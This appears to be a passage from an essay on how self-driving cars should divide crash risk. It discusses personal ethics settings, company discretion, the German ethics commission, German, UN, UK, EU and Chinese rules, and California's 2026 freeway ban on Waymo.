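### Why personal settings may leave everyone worse off

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that personal settings would create a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if no one had acted selfishly. Bonnefon and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked people which cars they would buy.

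Some invented figures show how it works. Two owners, A and B, each face 3 chances in a million of dying in a year if both their cars minimise total harm. An owner who switches to protecting passengers lowers their own risk by 1 and raises the other owner's by 3:

| | B's car minimises harm | B's car protects its passengers |
|---|---|---|
| **A's car minimises harm** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 6, B: 2 |
| **A's car protects its passengers** | A: 2, B: 6 | A: 5, B: 5 |

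If B's car minimises harm, A can reduce the risk from 3 to 2 by switching to a setting that protects A's own passengers. If B's car protects its passengers, the same switch reduces A's risk from 6 to 5. B has the same choice, so both switch and each faces a risk of 5. If neither had switched, each would have faced a risk of 3. Gogoll and Müller conclude that a mandatory setting that minimises harm best serves everybody's interest, even though it would sometimes sacrifice a car's own passengers.

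The argument depends on selfish settings harming other people more than they protect the owner. Geisslinger's simulations suggest that they do. Compared with a planner that minimised total risk, the selfish one reduced harm to the car's occupants by 0.35 points and increased harm to other road users by 0.99. These figures come from one set of simulated crashes, but their ratio is close to the one in the table. The table also makes the knob look better than it is by leaving out people who don't own cars. Someone who only walks and cycles would bear the added risk and have no setting to change.

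Patrick Lin, who devised the case of the two motorcyclists, opposed adjustable settings early on in *Here's a Terrible Idea* (Lin, 2014). *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both mandatory and personal settings. This position has the same problem as Daimler's refusal to weigh lives, because whoever wrote the cost function, most likely a company employee, would then make the choice.

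### Leaving it to companies

Companies know best what their cars can do. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, complains that philosophers and lawyers write rules for cars that do not exist. Present systems cannot reliably detect a person's age, sex or social status, and sometimes cannot tell how many people are ahead, so a rule that depends on such facts would be useless or harmful. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, although he wrote as a doctoral student and on his own behalf. His employer would benefit if lawmakers deferred to engineers, but the German commission had acknowledged much the same limits in the technology in 2017.

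Companies can also act quickly. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department invited comments on a first draft of its latest rules for driverless cars in April 2025, on a revision in December and on another in January 2026. By contrast, Waymo took about two months in the summer of 2026 to change how its cars handle freeway construction zones and put them back on the freeway. But by November they were driving into closed construction zones again, so the company's speed did not help much in this case.

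The main objection to letting companies decide is that they have an interest in the answer. Contissa and colleagues expect competition to favour cars that protect their passengers, because passengers choose which car to buy or hire and pedestrians don't. This may be less true of robotaxis, because a company that owns its whole fleet can expect claims from pedestrians as well as passengers, and so has a financial reason to protect both. But the strength of that reason depends on what each death would cost the company, and Himmelreich's example of rich and poor districts shows that this cost can be a very poor guide to what people are owed.

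Secrecy makes the conflict of interest worse because outsiders wouldn't notice if a company gave the passenger slightly more weight, such as the 1.15 in the example of the pedestrian, the cyclist and the barrier. The German commission wanted companies and regulators to develop guidance on programming as openly as possible and have an independent body review it. Without this kind of review, people who trust a company's expertise also have to trust its motives.

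### Asking the public, with limits

Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who had criticised the Munich planner, propose a democratic alternative in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025). Hölzer's review quotes their view that "we the people have to decide who to save and who to kill." They think lawmakers should give weight to public opinion without simply obeying it.

Paulo and Kirchmair adapt a method by Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane called *collective reflective equilibrium in practice*. Researchers first collect people's moral preferences in careful surveys and discard those that reflect bias or a badly designed question. They then compare the remaining preferences with what the leading moral theories imply. The better a policy fits both the preferences and the theories, the more support it has. If the result is unclear, Paulo and Kirchmair use human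 rights as a tie-breaker.

Paulo and Kirchmair's clearest example is age. The Moral Machine's users favoured the young, but many people choose equal treatment when a survey offers that option. Moral theories also conflict, since a follower of Kant would forbid any distinction by personal features, while a utilitarian might favour the young because they have more years ahead of them. Paulo and Kirchmair conclude that cars should ignore age, based on the right not to suffer discrimination, which covers age in most jurisdictions.

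Hölzer admires the book but finds the method underspecified. In John Rawls's original version of reflective equilibrium, people revise their principles and judgements in light of each other, but Paulo and Kirchmair seem only to add up two kinds of support. Hölzer also doubts that human rights add a separate reason, since the Kantian view already forbids discrimination. He points out that a tie-breaker may rule out some policies without choosing among the rest.

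The worked example supports that last criticism. None of its three paths depends on anyone's age, sex or status, so a right against such discrimination cannot settle whether the car should brake, drift or steer into the barrier. Human rights are more useful for deciding the cases often used in surveys than the ones a planner has to handle.

Hölzer also suspects a mistake in the evidence for the book's main empirical finding, that most people want cars to protect the larger group. Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6 per cent of Bigman and Gray's respondents still preferred to save more lives when they could choose equal treatment, and 17.9 per cent preferred equality. Hölzer reads the study's supplementary data as giving these figures the other way round. If he is right, the finding loses an important piece of support but keeps another, because the Moral Machine's users could also choose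 equal treatment with the sliders and their settings still favoured the larger group.

Paulo and Kirchmair argue that "Regulation needs to talk to code", meaning that lawmakers must write rules that software can carry out. They want these rules to take account of probabilities. Yet earlier in the book they defend trolley cases by setting probabilities aside, and Hölzer objects that they never explain how to reintroduce them. He asks how much harm a car may risk to people in the next lane to prevent a probable death in its own, a question that a vote for "saving the greater number" does not answer.

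His own proposal is to brake by default, because swerving adds risks the car cannot estimate well. He thinks this fits most of what Paulo and Kirchmair recommend. He also notes that Thomson changed her mind in 2008 about whether a bystander may turn the trolley, which makes the permission to redirect harm a weaker basis for a law. But a legislature that adopted this default would still be distributing risk, as it would under Davnall's similar rule.

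### What the German commission recommended

The German commission had fourteen members under a former constitutional judge, Udo Di Fabio. They included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, the head of a consumer federation, and executives of Daimler and Volkswagen. Several of the commission's twenty rules concern crashes.

One rule puts people before animals and property, which settles Carr's case of the dog in the road, at least in Germany. The car must hit the dog if swerving might break the owner's nose. If swerving would only damage the car, the commission's explanation favours sparing the dog, provided it counts as a highly developed animal. The commission knew the rule could give the wrong result, since damage to a road tanker might cause an oil spill that hurts many people. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and it would be right in most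 cases.

Another rule strictly prohibits any distinction based on age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids *offsetting* victims, which means treating some people's survival as making up for other people's deaths. But under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

The commission based the ban on offsetting partly on a 2006 judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The court rejected a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because sacrificing innocent passengers would treat them as mere instruments. A commission member interviewed in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* said that programming a car is different because the people on the plane are real and identifiable, while nobody knows whom a car will hit when engineers write its software. The commission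 compared this to compulsory vaccination, which may harm a few people but is in everyone's interest when nobody yet knows who will be harmed.

This comparison works only if, as the commission stipulated, the programming lowers everyone's risk equally. Suppose that 100 crashes each force a choice between two people together and one person alone, and that the pair is in the car's path half the time. Cars that never swerve would kill 100 people in pairs and 50 people on their own. Cars that minimise deaths would kill 100 people on their own and nobody in a pair. Total deaths would fall from 150 to 100, but anyone who is alone in more than half of such encounters, such as a widower who walks alone, would be worse off and could reasonably say that the rule was never in his interest.

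The commission stopped short of concluding that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It thought the answer might differ if all of them were already in danger, but it could not fully agree and asked for more research. It also held that people who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who don't. In the case of the oncoming truck, this rule would forbid sacrificing the pedestrian on the pavement to save the five people in the car.

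An engineer would find these rules hard to combine. A cost function that adds up everyone's risk counts as general programming to reduce injuries when the engineer writes it, but it trades one person for several when the car uses it. The commission partly acknowledged this difficulty in another rule, where it stated that nobody can program genuine dilemmas in a way that is beyond ethical question.

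### What German law requires

Parliament put part of this into law in 2021. The text is in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the German Road Traffic Act, which it last amended in May 2026. A car that drives itself without a driver in an approved area must have an accident-avoidance system that does the following:

- it aims to avoid and reduce harm;
- if it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it takes account of their importance and gives human life the highest priority;
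- if it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it does not weight them further by personal characteristics.

Lawmakers left out the ban on offsetting and the protection of uninvolved people. The statute therefore prescribes an outcome when a life conflicts with property, but when lives conflict with each other, it only forbids a criterion and does not specify whom the car should endanger.

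It is unclear whether the statute forbids a company to favour its passengers. The commission's examples of personal features were age, sex and constitution, which do not cover being in the car. A weight of 1.15 on the passenger's risk might conflict with the duty to reduce harm, but a lawyer could argue that it is not based on a personal characteristic. The wording is also somewhat unclear about frail people. A planner that identified a pedestrian as elderly and predicted a worse injury would give that person more protection, and a court would have to decide whether this was a forbidden weighting or just an accurate estimate.

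A ban on weighting also does not guarantee equal protection. Hölzer explains that cars may protect some groups less because of their sensors, their training data or the way engineers test them. Children, for example, are harder to detect because they are small. Unless someone measured how well a car detects children, a company could fully obey the statute and still sell a car that hits more of them. Hölzer wants lawmakers to decide how much of this inequality they will accept, and no rule described here does so.

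The statute is more specific about ordinary driving. If a car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop somewhere safe and propose a manoeuvre to its *technical supervisor*, a person who can approve manoeuvres and switch the car off. Waymo's managers decided for their whole fleet that cars may cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped truck. In Germany, a supervisor would have to approve each such crossing if it would otherwise be illegal. The car must also refuse any order from the supervisor that would endanger someone. Requiring approval keeps a person involved in each decision, but a fleet with many stranded cars could overwhelm its supervisors, as requests overwhelmed Waymo's remote team during the San Francisco blackout.

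The law also reduces secrecy, but not about the information that matters most in crash dilemmas. After an accident or near miss, the car's keeper must have a record of its position, speed, acceleration and software version, and an injured person can demand the data needed for a claim. The required record does not include the planner's weights, so a pedestrian's lawyer could find out the car's speed without learning how much weight its software gave to the pedestrian's life.

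### Rules elsewhere

UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane, comes closer to prescribing a path. According to Hölzer, it allows the car to swerve in an emergency only if swerving is at least as safe as braking for the car's occupants and for other road users, does not cause another collision, and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. The regulation was not written with pedestrians in the lane in mind, but its first condition could rule out swerving in the worked example, where both alternatives to braking increase the passenger's risk. If a swerve has to be at least as safe for the occupants considered separately, the car must brake, even though steering into the barrier has the lowest total risk.

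Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles designed to make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company, called the *authorised self-driving entity*, must take responsibility for how each authorised car drives, while the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences arising from how the system drives. The Act does not specify whom the company should protect. The standard of a careful and competent driver also gives little guidance in a dilemma because, as Carr observed, some good drivers would swerve for the dog and some would not.

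The European Union's new Product Liability Directive deals only with compensation. It treats software as a product, so a manufacturer is liable for defective driving software just as it is for defective brakes. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the company refuses. Such an order could reveal a planner's weights, but only after someone has been hurt.

China's science ministry published ethics guidance for developers of driving automation in 2025. The guidance puts human safety first, but it is advisory and has no penalties of its own. The Chinese government has been firmer about advertising. Hölzer mentions that after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car, the government told carmakers to stop using the terms "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" for driver assistance.

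| Rule | What it does about a crash | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| German commission's rules | Prescribe people before animals and property; forbid weighing by personal features | Advice since 2017 |
| German Road Traffic Act | Prescribes life before property; forbids weighing by personal features | In force |
| UN Regulation 157 | Prescribes braking unless a swerve meets its conditions | In force for Level 3 lane-keeping |
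| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Names who answers; sets an overall standard | Law, with full operation planned for late 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Names who pays | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Chinese guidance | States priorities for developers | Advice since 2025 |

Lawmakers are willing to rank people above dogs and to forbid distinctions that most people find offensive. But they have mostly avoided Marcus's question of how a car should divide danger between its passenger and a stranger, so companies still make that choice.

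### Taking Waymo off the freeway

A regulator can restrict driverless cars without any rule about whom to save, as California did with Waymo. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November the Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from carrying passengers or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways.

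The department had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that department spokesman Jonathan Groveman said cars had kept entering zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present". Waymo itself had described more than a dozen such incursions in a federal recall report in June. It resumed freeway trips in late July after updating its software.

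The ban has no end date. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that before the ban can be lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are supposed to handle. Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions.

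The department issued the order six days after the cars entered the closure, and it did not have to show that anybody was hurt or to blame. It could act this quickly because Waymo needs a permit, and the company must prove that its cars are safe enough before the restriction is lifted. German authorities have a similar power, since a company that challenges the withdrawal of its permit cannot keep operating under it during the challenge.

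Police in San Bruno, California, had no driver to ticket when they stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in 2025. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) describes new California rules under which driverless cars can receive citations and local officials can keep them out of an area during an emergency.

All these powers work best against behaviour that people can see. A video of a robotaxi overtaking the highway patrol is hard to ignore. But if a company let its cars pass slightly closer to cyclists, there would be nothing obvious to film, and a regulator would learn of the change only if the company reported it or someone analysed several years of injuries.

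### Whether approval moves responsibility to the public

When a legislature permits driverless cars, it accepts that they will injure some people. The German commission wrote that accountability shifts from motorists to manufacturers and operators, and also to the bodies that make "infrastructure, policy and legal decisions". Holding both companies and public bodies responsible seems right, because sharing responsibility doesn't reduce it, just as a lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer is no less responsible if a second lifeguard does the same.

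A legislature's share of responsibility depends partly on how much it decided. Suppose a law requires cars to brake in lane in every emergency, and a car does so and kills a pedestrian whom it could have spared by steering into a barrier. The lawmakers chose that policy, and the company's only lawful alternative was not to sell the car. The EU directive reflects this by letting a manufacturer escape liability if it shows that the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement. But if the law only forbids giving people different weight because of their age, the company still chooses everything else in the planner, and if the law only names who must pay, the company still makes the whole choice.

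What the lawmakers knew also matters. In Germany, the federal motor authority relies partly on the manufacturer's binding declaration that the car meets the legal requirements, including the crash rule, when it grants a permit. If the company knows that its software detects children badly and does not say so, the authority's approval does not excuse the company. A company that helped write a rule cannot hold the public wholly responsible for it either, and two of the German commission's fourteen members came from carmakers.

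Voters know even less than regulators, and some will have opposed the law. Paulo and Kirchmair's claim that "we the people" decide is therefore better as an argument for public debate than as an account of who is to blame after a crash. Citizens who benefit from safer roads may owe something to the people the cars injure, even if they are not at fault. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argued the same about users.

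A lawful product can still result from a bad decision. The early Pintos met the federal standards of their day, but few people think this excused the executives who had seen the crash tests. The manager who lets a fleet pass closer to cyclists is in a similar position. The cars would easily meet a standard based on careful human driving with either setting. The regulator has therefore approved both without comparing them, but the manager has still chosen the one that injures more people.
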